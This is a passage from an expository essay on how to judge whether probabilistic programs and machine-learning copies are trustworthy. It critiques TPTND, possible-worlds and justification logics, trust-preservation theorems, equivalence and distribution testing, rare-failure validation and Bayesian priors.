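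The default verdict within TPTND can also change with the choice of interval formula. D'Asaro and colleagues mention a simpler interval, the normal approximation f ± 1.96√(f(1 − f)/n). After one run, f is either 0 or 1, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The verdict is then distrust for every program with a target probability strictly between 0 and 1, whatever its first output. This formula is unsuitable for a few runs, and anyone reading a TPTND verdict on a short series needs to know which formula produced it.

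With many runs, the two systems' verdicts reverse. A coin that shows 5,200 heads in 10,000 tosses passes the Trust? check with a tolerance of 1/20, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.510 to 0.530, which excludes 0.5, so TPTND's verdict is distrust. Given enough runs, TPTND's rule, like any significance test, will reject a program with even a tiny bias.

Extending the sample can make it arbitrarily rare to trust a program whose probability differs from the target. But a program that matches the target exactly still falls outside the 95% interval, and is wrongly distrusted, in about 5% of long series, however long they are. D'Asaro and colleagues' claim that a larger sample can make wrong verdicts arbitrarily rare is therefore true only for mistaken trust. Making mistaken distrust rarer as well would require raising the confidence level as the number of runs grows.

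The right default depends on the use. A board-game player can reasonably trust a new die by default, but an employer should not do the same with software that decides who gets an interview. A third verdict, "undecided", would help in both cases. One could conclude trust only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, distrust only if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise collect more data. With a tolerance of 0.05, the die with 8 fives in 30 throws would need more throws, because its interval of 0.123 to 0.459 lies only partly inside the accepted range of 0.117 to 0.217.

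### Possible outputs and actual runs as worlds

*A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations* (Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2024) explains what makes a statement of trust true, whereas proof rules show which steps are allowed. It uses possible worlds, which logicians normally use to interpret words like "necessarily" and "possibly".

In a *theoretical model*, each world contains one possible output of an ideal process. A fair die has six worlds, one for each face, and the probability of an output is the share of worlds that contain it. For the shortlist, Kubyshkina and Primiero represent the target of 0.52 with 50 worlds, and a woman is selected in 26 of them. In an *empirical model*, each world is an actual run, so 18 throws of a die make 18 worlds, and an output's observed frequency is the share of worlds that contain it. A *joint model* combines the two, and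 trust is true in it if the theoretical probability and the observed frequency differ by at most ε(n).

Kubyshkina and Primiero prove that TPTND is sound and complete for these models. Soundness means that anything derivable from a set of assumptions is true in every model where those assumptions are true, and completeness means that anything true in all those models is derivable from the assumptions. The rules and the models therefore define the same notion of trust, but the proof cannot show that this notion is a good one, because the user chooses the threshold in both.

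Their main example is a simulated die that gives three threes, eight fives and one one in 18 throws. Using the normal approximation, they conclude that the die is trustworthy for threes and untrustworthy for fives and ones. The verdict on ones depends on the formula. The approximate interval ends at 0.161, just below the fair probability of 1/6, but the exact interval runs from 0.001 to 0.273 and would lead them to trust the die for ones. Distrust seems too harsh, since a fair die lands on one no more than once in about 17% of 18-throw series.

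The models also show how a tester can change the verdict by selecting runs. Kubyshkina and Primiero let an agent consider any subset of the runs, and note that threes have a frequency of 1/6 in the first six throws but 1/3 in throws five to ten. They regard this as harmless, since each frequency is correct for its own runs. But a tester could also drop six of the eight fives. The remaining 12 throws would contain two fives, which is the expected share. The die would then be trusted on fives, even though it failed on them when all 18 throws were counted. A trust statement is therefore of little use to someone who does not know how the tester chose the runs.

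Kubyshkina and Primiero describe trustworthiness and untrustworthiness as mutually exclusive but not exhaustive, so a program could have neither property. Under their conditions, this is possible only if nobody has run the program or it has no target. Otherwise, the gap between the observed frequency and the target is either within the threshold or beyond it.

An extension comes closer to addressing the problem of thin evidence by separating being trustworthy from being *known* to be trustworthy. An agent knows that a program is trustworthy if the program is judged trustworthy after n runs and would still be judged so after any number of further runs. Its example is two dice that both show 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in their first six throws. After that, one shows only sixes, while the other repeats the sequence forever. Both are trustworthy for the output 1 after six throws, but only the repeating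 die is known to be trustworthy.

The die that gets stuck on six is apparently no longer trusted for ones by the twelfth throw. With an exact 95% interval, this would take until the thirty-second throw, although the die would be distrusted for sixes from the tenth.

Oddly, under this definition, the owners of the two dice have exactly the same evidence after six throws, but only one of them has knowledge. Which one depends on throws that have not happened yet, and neither owner could find out. The definition is also too strict for real randomness. A fair die's frequencies keep fluctuating, and if someone recalculates a 95% interval after every throw in an endless series, the interval will almost certainly miss 1/6 at some point. Nobody could therefore know that a fair die is trustworthy. The repeating die meets the definition only because it is not random, a simplification that Kubyshkina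 and Primiero acknowledge.

### Trust as knowing of a justification

A TPTND verdict is the same for everyone who uses the same runs, target and threshold. Trust as an attitude can vary between users, because one may have read a test report that another has not. Genco (2024), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, accounts for this by defining trust so that an agent trusts a program with a task only if the agent knows that there is a justification for a suitable statement about the program.

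The logic expresses the parts of this condition as K_a A, which means that agent a knows A, and j : A, which means that j is a justification for A. Genco compares justifications to the evidence in a trial rather than to mathematical proofs. A proof can also be excellent evidence, but only if the agent can access and understand it. If a proof that a die program is fair sits unread in an archive, it gives the players no reason to trust the program.

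On this account, an agent who knows of no evidence for a program does not trust it. This reverses TPTND's default for short series, but it does not mean the agent distrusts the program, since an agent can lack a justification for relying on a program without having one for rejecting it.

The formal rules are stricter than the comparison with a court trial suggests. They allow the step from j : A to A, so only true statements can have justifications. Suppose a biased die happens to give perfectly balanced frequencies over 600 throws. A court would accept this misleading record as evidence that the die is fair. In Genco's logic, nothing can justify the statement that the die is fair, because it is false. A player who relies on the record would only seem to have a justification, and could not discover this from the throws.

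Genco also wants trust to depend on how a program is presented. A user may trust software from an official website and distrust a pirated copy, even if the code is the same. Many logics could not represent this, because they allow a name to be replaced with any other name for the same thing. Genco restricts such replacements inside statements about knowledge. He also leaves out a rule, common in logics of justification, that would supply a justification for every provable statement. Even if the two copies are provably identical, the user may know of no evidence for this, so trust in one copy does not automatically extend to the other. If the user does know of such evidence, such as matching checksums, the justification for the official copy also covers the pirated one.

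## Whether trust carries over to combined and copied programs

Most programs contain other programs or pass outputs to them. A tester who has already checked the parts would save a lot of work if they could infer from those checks that the whole is trustworthy. D'Asaro and colleagues give a theorem that seems to allow this inference for some combinations in TPTND, but its proof contains an arithmetic mistake. Similarly, developers who retrain a trusted program or replace part of it want to know whether the new version deserves the same trust.

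### The preservation theorem

TPTND has several operations for combining outputs. The *pair* operation combines the outputs of two programs that run side by side. If one gives output α with frequency f and the other gives output β with frequency g, the pair gives "α and β" with frequency f · g. The *either-output* operation adds the frequencies of two different outputs of the same program, such as ones and twos from a die.

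Two further operations handle a program that depends on another program's output. One records the dependence without changing the frequency, and the other multiplies frequencies. In the paper's example, when a fair coin lands heads, a second coin lands tails 45% of the time, so the expected share of heads followed by tails is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

The theorem covers the pair operation and the two dependence operations. If every observed frequency used in one of these operations is less than ε from its expected probability, the resulting frequency is also less than ε from its expected probability. D'Asaro and colleagues conclude that anyone who can derive trust in the parts can derive trust in the result.

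D'Asaro and colleagues exclude the either-output operation because its errors can add up. If a die's frequencies of ones and twos are each 0.05 too high, its frequency of "one or two" is 0.1 too high. In their 2022 preprint, they still claimed that the reverse operation preserves trust. This operation subtracts the frequency of twos from that of "one or two" to find the frequency of ones. Its errors can add up too: if the frequency of "one or two" is 0.05 too high and that of twos is 0.05 too low, the frequency of ones is 0.1 too high. They dropped the claim in the 2025 journal version.

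### Errors that add up

The proof for pairs relies on the claim that the error of a product is at most the larger of the two separate errors, which is not always true. Suppose two independent programs should each succeed with probability 0.8, but each succeeds in 90% of its runs, an error of 0.1. Both should succeed together with probability 0.64, but the product of their frequencies is 0.81, an error of 0.17. With a tolerance of 0.12, each program would pass but the pair would fail.

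The proof for the dependence operation that multiplies frequencies uses the same step. If the first coin in the paper's example lands heads 60% of the time and the second responds with tails 55% of the time, both errors are again 0.1. The combined frequency is 0.33 instead of 0.225, an error of 0.105. The only remaining operation does not change the frequency, so the theorem is trivially true for it. The journal version keeps the faulty step.

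A weaker bound does hold. Let f₁ and f₂ be the observed frequencies and a₁ and a₂ the expected probabilities. Then

f₁f₂ − a₁a₂ = f₁(f₂ − a₂) + a₂(f₁ − a₁).

Since f₁ and a₂ are at most 1, the error of the product is at most the *sum* of the separate errors. The formula also shows that the original step holds if one frequency is too high and the other too low, or if f₁ + a₂ is at most 1. Pairs of faces from two roughly fair dice meet the second condition. Parts of a larger program often don't, because each part should succeed most of the time.

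The mistake also matters when the verdict depends on a 95% confidence interval. Suppose two coins should each show heads with probability 0.6, and each shows heads in 20 of 25 tosses. The exact interval for each coin, 0.593 to 0.932, contains 0.6, so TPTND's verdict on each is trust. If both coins land heads together in 16 of the 25 tosses, matching the product rule, the interval for the pair is 0.425 to 0.820. This excludes the pair's target of 0.36, so the verdict is distrust. If the coins really show heads 80% of the time, the joint test has detected a fault that the separate tests missed.

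Adding one part at a time extends the bound to any number of parts. The table gives an example in which each step of a program should succeed with probability 0.99 but actually succeeds with probability 0.98. The steps are independent, and the program succeeds only if all of them do.

| Steps | Target for the program | Actual probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.817 | 0.087 |
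| 100 | 0.366 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 | 0.0065 |

For ten steps, the gap is close to the bound of 0.1. For 100 steps, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. For 500 steps, the gap is smaller than for a single step, but only because success is rare either way. The program should succeed about once in 150 attempts and actually succeeds about once in 24,000, yet it would pass with a tolerance of 0.01.

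A tester can ensure that a chain of k independent steps stays within a tolerance of ε by requiring each step to stay within ε/k. This is often stricter than necessary, because chance errors in different steps partly cancel. Systematic errors in the same direction do not cancel, and more runs do not remove them. D'Asaro and colleagues also prove that, for all their operations, the error of a combined frequency tends to 0 as the number of runs grows, provided that each part's real probabilities equal its expected ones. The result therefore does not cover a part that passes because its bias is within the tolerance.

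Calculating a component's output frequencies from those of the combined program can magnify an error. Suppose a pair of outputs should have probability 0.1, and the two separate outputs should have probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. If the observed frequency of the pair is 0.12 and that of the first output is exactly 0.2, dividing 0.12 by 0.2 gives 0.6 for the second output, so an error of 0.02 for the pair becomes an error of 0.1 for the second output. The preservation theorem does not cover this operation.

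### Parts that depend on each other

If the parts are not independent, even the sum of their errors is no longer a bound. For example, two fair coins that always land alike may each show heads in exactly half of the tosses, so that neither has any error. The product rule predicts two heads in a quarter of the tosses, but they occur in half. It also predicts heads on the first coin and tails on the second in a quarter of the tosses, but this never happens. The pair is therefore off by 0.25 on each of these outcomes.

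TPTND excludes such cases by assuming that programs with different names are independent. But even independent programs rarely match the product rule exactly in a finite series. In one of the paper's examples, one coin lands heads in two of three throws and another lands tails in one of three. The rule gives the pair a frequency of 2/9, which is impossible in a series of three paired throws.

Another example lists 18 throws of each of two dice. The first die shows a one 12 times and the second shows a two 3 times, so the product of the two frequencies is 1/9. D'Asaro and colleagues match the throws in order, find that two of the 18 pairs are a one followed by a two, which is also 1/9, and call the experiment a success. If the second die had given the same numbers in a different order, there could have been between zero and three such pairs. A tester therefore has to count the pairs, because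 the separate frequencies do not determine how often the pair occurs.

An analyst who knows why two programs depend on each other can include the reason in a TPTND derivation. In one example, program A outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it outputs 0, programs B and C must output 0, and if it outputs 1, each of them chooses 0 or 1 at random. B and C each output 1 a quarter of the time. Both output 1 an eighth of the time, which is twice the product of their separate probabilities. The analyst can calculate this correctly by considering the two cases for A separately.

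When programs are black boxes, nobody may know that they share a dependency, such as a source of random numbers. Wrongly assuming independence can make an error bound far too low. In GNU GMP's primality test, for example, the tiny error bound for 15 rounds came from multiplying the bounds for single rounds, which is valid only if the rounds are independent.

If each of a program's ten steps fails in at most 1% of runs, then at most 10% of runs include a failed step, even if the failures are dependent. This is because the share of runs with a failure is highest when no two steps fail in the same run. But the 1% limit has to hold inside the combined program, where each step receives its input from the step before it. A step may fail much more often on those inputs than on the ones the tester chose.

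### Four kinds of trustworthy copy

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025; journal version 2026) use "copy" broadly in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*. A machine-learning system results from applying a learning algorithm to training data, and a copy is a system that differs from the original in one of the two. For example, a bank might train a second credit-scoring model on the same historical data with different settings, or retrain the first on data from a local branch. Ceragioli and Primiero compare the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to each possible answer about the same person.

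Their main example is software that estimates how severe a patient's hepatitis is. Suppose doctors care only about moderate, major and extreme cases, and the original program gives one patient the probabilities in the first row below. The other rows show the probabilities from possible copies.

| System | Absent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
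| Justifiably trustworthy copy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Equally trustworthy copy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weakly trustworthy copy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Almost trustworthy copy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A copy is *justifiably trustworthy* if it gives every answer the same probability as the original, and *equally trustworthy* if it does so for the relevant answers. It is *weakly trustworthy* if it gives each relevant answer at least the original's probability and rules out exactly the same answers as the original. An *almost trustworthy* copy only has to give each relevant answer at least the original's probability, so it may rule out minor hepatitis even if the original does not.

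A justifiably trustworthy copy meets all four definitions, and every equally or weakly trustworthy copy is also almost trustworthy. Equal and weak trustworthiness do not imply each other. The weakly trustworthy copy in the table changes the relevant probabilities, so it is not equally trustworthy. A copy that keeps those probabilities but moves all the minor cases to "absent" is equally but not weakly trustworthy. If every answer is relevant, the four definitions are equivalent, because probabilities add up to 1 and none can rise unless another falls.

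Agreement between systems can also suggest why the original works. If systems trained on patient data from two hospitals give the same answers, the two groups of patients may have similar medical patterns, or the algorithm may be good at ignoring misleading ones. Ceragioli and Primiero recommend repeating the comparison with more training sets to rule out coincidence. But agreement does not show that the answers are good. The original credit-scoring model in their example discriminates against some groups, and a justifiably trustworthy copy would do the same.

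The two weaker definitions reflect a precautionary principle, since overestimating the probability of a serious disease may lead only to further tests. Ceragioli and Primiero's examples describe a slight overestimate, but the definitions don't limit its size. If six is the only relevant face, a simulated die that always shows six is an almost trustworthy copy of a fair die. One that shows six 95% of the time and each other face 1% of the time is even weakly trustworthy. Neither is trustworthy in Genco and Primiero's sense if the target is a fair die and the tolerance is small.

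But the definitions are also extremely strict, because none of them includes a tolerance. A copy that gives moderate hepatitis a probability of 0.149 instead of 0.15 fails all four. Exact agreement is impossible to confirm from a black-box program's outputs, since even two fair coins, each tossed 100 times, show the same number of heads only about 6% of the time.

### Copies of copies

Each of the four relations carries over from copy to copy, as long as the relevant answers stay the same. For example, if a second copy is almost trustworthy with respect to the first, and the first is almost trustworthy with respect to the original, then the second is almost trustworthy with respect to the original. Ceragioli and Primiero also show that if two originals are identical, an almost trustworthy copy of one is almost trustworthy with respect to an equally trustworthy copy of the other.

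Their other results about combinations are mostly negative. Starting from two identical systems, they construct two infinite sequences of copies that never agree exactly again, although each copy is weakly trustworthy with respect to the one before it. In the hepatitis software, for example, each copy in the first sequence could move half of the remaining probability of "absent" to "moderate", and each copy in the second could move a third. The probability of "absent" would then be 0.25 in the first sequence and 0.33 in the second after one step, and 0.125 and 0.22 after two.

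In this example the two lines eventually approach each other, although Ceragioli and Primiero call them diverging, since the probability of "absent" tends to 0 and that of "moderate" to 0.65 in both. The drift away from the original is more worrying, because every later copy still counts as weakly trustworthy with respect to the original, which gave "moderate" a probability of only 0.15.

A tolerance would limit how far each copy can drift from the one before and make the definitions usable with observed frequencies. But trust would no longer carry over through a series of copies. If each copy may differ from the one before by up to 0.05, the tenth may differ from the original by up to 0.5. Developers can avoid this by comparing every new version with the original instead of the latest copy.

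### Questions that combine several answers

Ceragioli and Primiero also examine whether the four relations still hold when a question contains "and", "or", "if" or "not". Justifiable and equal trustworthiness hold with all four words. Weak and almost trustworthiness hold with "and", "or" and "if" but fail with "not", because a copy that gives extreme hepatitis a higher probability than the original must give "not extreme" a lower one. They can also fail when one splits a combined answer into its parts. Suppose the copy and the original both give "major or extreme" a probability of 0.6, but the copy gives "extreme" 0.3 and the original gives it 0.2. The copy then gives "major" 0.3, compared with the original's 0.4.

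Their rule for "and" allows for dependence by multiplying the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second *given the first*. For two fair coins that always land alike, this gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which is correct. But the tester needs more information to apply the rule. Two diagnostic systems may agree about chickenpox and about hepatitis but disagree about how likely a patient is to have both. To exclude this, the tester must also compare the systems' hepatitis estimates for patients with chickenpox, or know that both systems treat the diseases as independent.

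Ceragioli and Primiero mention a related problem with fairness, which is that a system that treats each of two groups fairly may not be fair to people who belong to both. Suppose a bank's applicants divide evenly into majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women, and the original model approves 60% of each. A copy that approves 40% of majority men and minority women, and 80% of majority women and minority men, still approves 60% of each gender and 60% of each ethnicity. Anyone who compares the two models by gender and by ethnicity separately will find no difference, although the copy has cut the approval rate for minority women by a third.

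## How many runs it takes to justify trust

Finding no difference between a program and its target shows little if the program has run only a few times. Suppose a simulated coin lands heads 22 times in 40 tosses. Its frequency of 0.55 is within 1/20 of the target of 0.5, so the Trust? operator returns True. The 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.70, which includes 0.5, so TPTND's verdict is also trust. But a coin that lands heads 65% of the time would give 22 heads or fewer in about one in eight series of 40 tosses.

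The statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) warned against this mistake in a short note titled *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, but it remains common in science. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested only on a non-significant result.

### Equivalence testing

A tester can show from a finite number of runs that a coin's heads probability is close enough to 0.5, though not that it is exactly 0.5. In an *equivalence test*, the tester assumes that the program is off target by at least the tolerance and looks for evidence against this. For a coin with a tolerance of 0.05, the tester has to reject both the hypothesis that the heads probability is 0.55 or more and the hypothesis that it is 0.45 or less. Rejecting both amounts to finding that the whole confidence interval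 lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that two tests at the usual 5% level correspond to a 90% interval, so requiring a 95% interval is stricter.

Combining this test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results. The intervals below use the normal approximation.

| Heads | 95% interval | Includes 0.5? | Inside 0.45 to 0.55? | Conclusion |
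|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 40 | 0.396 to 0.704 | yes | no | undecided |
| 505 of 1,000 | 0.474 to 0.536 | yes | yes | close enough |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 0.510 to 0.530 | no | yes | biased, but close enough |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.570 to 0.630 | no | no | too biased |

The Trust? operator and TPTND gave different results for the third coin. Both results were partly right, because the coin is almost certainly biased but the bias is almost certainly smaller than the tolerance.

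For a coin that lands heads about half the time, the 95% interval extends about 0.98/√n on either side of the observed frequency. The coin passes if the whole interval lies within 0.05 of one half, which requires at least 385 tosses. With so few tosses, even a fair coin will usually fail. With 386, it passes only if it shows exactly 193 heads, which happens about 4% of the time. By Lakens's sample-size formula, applied to a single coin, a fair coin needs about 1,050 tosses for an 80% chance of passing, or 857 with a 90% interval. A coin with a heads probability of 0.54 is also within the tolerance, but it needs about 19,500 tosses for the same chance, because the interval has to fit into the remaining 0.01. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the numbers for a fair coin and puts the 0.54 coin outside the tolerance.

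By this standard, 30 shortlisted candidates are too few to certify the CV software in D'Asaro and colleagues' example with a tolerance of 0.05. The interval is far too wide, whatever the share of women on the shortlist.

The tester must choose the tolerance before seeing the results. Drug regulators use a fixed one. They accept a copy of a drug if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the amounts that the copy and the original deliver to the blood lies between 0.80 and 1.25. For psychologists who have no such guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their sample is large enough to detect. This is a poor rule for programs, because the error the user must accept would then depend on how many runs the tester can make. With only 100 tosses, the tolerance would be about 0.16.

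### Programs with many possible outputs

A die has only six outputs to check, but many programs have thousands or millions. *Distribution testing* is the study of how many runs of a black-box source it takes to tell whether its outputs follow a given distribution. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2024) surveys the results. Learning the whole distribution of a program with k possible outputs to within a total variation distance of ε takes on the order of k/ε² runs. Deciding whether all k outputs are equally likely or the program is more than ε away from this takes only about √k/ε², as the statistician Liam Paninski proved in 2008. With a million outputs and an ε of 0.1, these formulas give 100 million and 100,000 runs, apart from constant factors. Equal probabilities are essentially the hardest case, so a test for them can be adapted to any other known distribution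 with about the same number of runs.

A tester can judge whether a program gives a million possible outputs equally often after seeing at most a tenth of them. One method is to count the pairs of runs that agree and reject the program if there are too many. This works because two runs agree with probability 1/k if all k outputs are equally likely, and any other distribution over the same outputs makes agreement more likely. If the distribution is more than ε from uniform, the probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k.

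The earlier program should give 100 outputs equally often but never gives half of them, so two of its runs match with probability 1/50 instead of 1/100. 100 runs make 4,950 pairs, so the tester expects about 50 matches from a correct program and about 99 from this one. Chance usually shifts these counts by no more than about 10, so a cut-off at 74 separates the two programs well. If there were a million outputs and the program omitted half of them, 10,000 runs would give about the same two counts.

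The coincidence test checks for an exact match, but frequency-based trustworthiness allows a tolerance. Suppose a program should give each of a million outputs equally often, but it gives one of them 1% of the time and the rest equally often. Its total variation distance from the target is only about 0.01, which many users would accept. However, two runs agree about 100 times as often as they should, so the test rejects the program.

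A test that reliably accepts such programs needs two thresholds, a distance ε₁ within which it must accept and a larger distance ε₂ beyond which it must reject. Either answer is allowed between them, because no finite series of runs can separate a program just inside a limit from one just outside it. According to Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, the number of runs needed for a program with k possible outputs rises from about √k to about k/log k when ε₁ is a fixed fraction of ε₂, such as half. For a million outputs, that means about 72,000 runs instead of 1,000, before multiplying by factors that depend on the two distances. They also calculate how much tolerance is possible without extra runs, and for a million outputs it is only on the order of 0.001. Testers can manage with far fewer runs if they can do more than observe outputs,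 for instance by requesting outputs from a chosen subset, as the sampler tester Barbarik does.

### Free text

None of these methods is practical for programs that produce written answers. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words, so even a method that needs only the square root of that many runs would need 10³⁰. At a billion runs a second, that would take more than 30 trillion years. Nobody could write down a target probability for each sequence either, even after excluding the nonsensical ones, which are the majority.

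The tester therefore has to sort the texts into a few groups and set a target for each group. Suppose a language model writes short stories about doctors, and half of the doctors should be women. With two groups, this is no harder than testing a coin, and about 1,050 stories would probably be enough for a tolerance of 0.05.

The result then holds only for that grouping. Canonne cites a theorem that processing outputs, such as by sorting them into groups, can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions. So if the groups have the wrong frequencies, the texts do too, but the groups can have the right frequencies even when those of the texts are far off. The model could write about women half the time and still make every doctor who kills a patient by mistake a woman. Sorting the stories into four groups, by the doctor's gender and whether the doctor makes a fatal mistake,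 would reveal this, but it would miss a difference in how the stories describe the doctors' looks. A user who hears that the model is trustworthy needs to know which groups the tester used.

Sorting also introduces errors. If the sorting software mistakes one in ten stories about women for stories about men and never makes the opposite mistake, a model that writes about women exactly half the time will seem to do so 45% of the time. Generating more stories only makes the tester more confident in the wrong figure. Before relying on the counts, the tester should have people sort a sample of the same stories by hand.

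### Failures too rare to observe

A tolerance of 0.05 is useless for an output that should never occur. A program that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

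An image generator that produces no kitten in 1,000 requests for a sandwich may still produce one in every 333 requests. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a kitten, or about 4,740 runs if one kitten appears. Even a program that fails on average once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

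Testing the most critical software this way is impractical because it would take too many runs. Aviation rules require some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this requirement as reasonable because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, showing that one program meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

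In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets it fails once in ten billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

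The testing time needed depends partly on how often the program receives inputs in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing cannot process inputs much faster than normal use does. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster and cheaper computers make much longer tests feasible. They add that the doubts are then about the testing equipment and whatever decides if each output is right. If the checking software cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, even a billion outputs without a reported failure are no evidence that this kind is rare.

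### What other evidence can add

Both 1993 papers discuss whether other evidence could make up for the missing hours of testing. The history of repairs is one possibility, since a program should fail less often as its developers remove faults. But the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair helps less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the testing had lasted 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and another long test is needed to be confident that it hasn't.

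Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate of improvement in six experimental programs. In one of them, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

Another strategy is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them give. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures were independent, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli report, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Measuring how often highly reliable versions fail together would take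 as long as testing a single program to the required level of reliability.

Proofs need no running time, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof may contain an error, and that the formal description it relies on may leave out something about the program or its surroundings. A developer's good record helps only a little, because few developers have completed enough comparable projects. Combining all the evidence justifies more confidence than testing alone, but they think it is still far too little to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They prefer to design the program's surroundings so that such reliable software isn't needed. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that the failure rate is that low takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

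### Starting from prior beliefs

Evidence from outside the test can enter the calculation as a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents what someone believes before the first run. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the results. The *beta reputation system*, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002 for rating traders on the internet, is a simple example. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the score is

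(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The score is the probability that the next outcome will be good, assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before testing. An untested program scores 1/2. Eight successes in ten runs raise the score to 9/12, or 0.75, and 800 in 1,000 raise it to about 0.799. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same formula, with s = 0, to a developer's record. If all ten of a developer's past projects succeeded, the eleventh has an 11/12 chance of succeeding.

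The score alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. A program with 500 successes and 500 failures scores 1/2, and so does one that has never run. Assuming that every rate is equally likely is also not fully neutral, because the result depends on how the outputs are grouped. An untested die has a 1/2 probability of showing five if the outcomes are "five" and "not five", but a 1/6 probability if the six faces are treated alike.

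A different prior can change the conclusion drawn from a short series. If a user considered all heads probabilities equally likely before seeing the coin land heads 22 times in 40 tosses, they should now put the chance that it is within 0.05 of fair at about 41%. A user whose prior comes from 500 heads and 500 tails in earlier tosses should put that chance above 99%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the earlier tosses, so it depends on how good the reasons are for counting them.

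This is also why prior beliefs cannot make up for too little testing of aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who begins with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours after a test of only 1,000 essentially has to start out believing the program will run that long. Without such strong beliefs, they add, Bayesian and traditional methods generally agree to within a factor of ten.

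### The wolf and the husky

Petrolo and colleagues connect the two schools of statistics with their two senses of trust. *Frequentists* treat a probability as a long-run frequency, and *Bayesians* also use probabilities for degrees of belief. In the paper's example, a classifier that has passed its tests labels two pictures as wolves, but one of them shows a Siberian husky. Someone who knows little about dogs accepts both labels. A dog trainer recognises the husky and rejects that label, but still regards the classifier as trustworthy, because one error hardly affects its record.

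Both people have what Petrolo and colleagues regard as frequentist trust, which requires evidence that the system behaves as expected. Only the first person has Bayesian trust in the label "wolf" for the husky, because Bayesian trust also requires the output to be compatible with the person's "pragmatic background", the beliefs they held before using the system.

The example distinguishes trusting a program's record from accepting one of its outputs, which any user of a classifier needs to do. The link with statistics is looser. In frequentist terms, Petrolo and colleagues associate trust with the P-value, calculated on the hypothesis that no statistically significant relationship exists between two sets of data. For a program with a target distribution, the hypothesis should be that its outputs have the target probabilities. Even then, a high P-value would not establish a match, as the coin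 with 22 heads shows. An equivalence test, which is also frequentist, would suit their definition better.

Their Bayesian definition contains no probabilities. An output is either compatible with the person's beliefs or not, and nothing requires those beliefs to change in response to the data. Their version of Bayes' theorem could supply both the probabilities and a rule for updating beliefs, but they use P(*Result*) first for the share of tests with a certain result and then for a person's prior belief. They also give the two people different likelihoods, although how often the classifier labels a husky "wolf" is a fact about the classifier.

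The example works if we apply Bayes' theorem to the animal in the picture. Suppose both people know that the classifier answers "wolf" for 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies, so they disagree only about the animal. The newcomer thinks a wolf and a husky are equally likely, so the label "wolf" raises the newcomer's probability of a wolf from 50% to 95%. The trainer has looked at the picture and puts the probability at 1%, so the same label raises it only to about 16%.

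The newcomer and the trainer do not differ in the way frequentist and Bayesian statistics do. A Bayesian can also judge the classifier's overall record, as the beta formula does, and may even trust an untested program based on a prior. Petrolo and colleagues rule out trusting an untested program by making frequentist trust a condition of the Bayesian kind. They make the comparison cautiously, writing that the second kind "seems to align" with a Bayesian interpretation.

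### The same program, running independently

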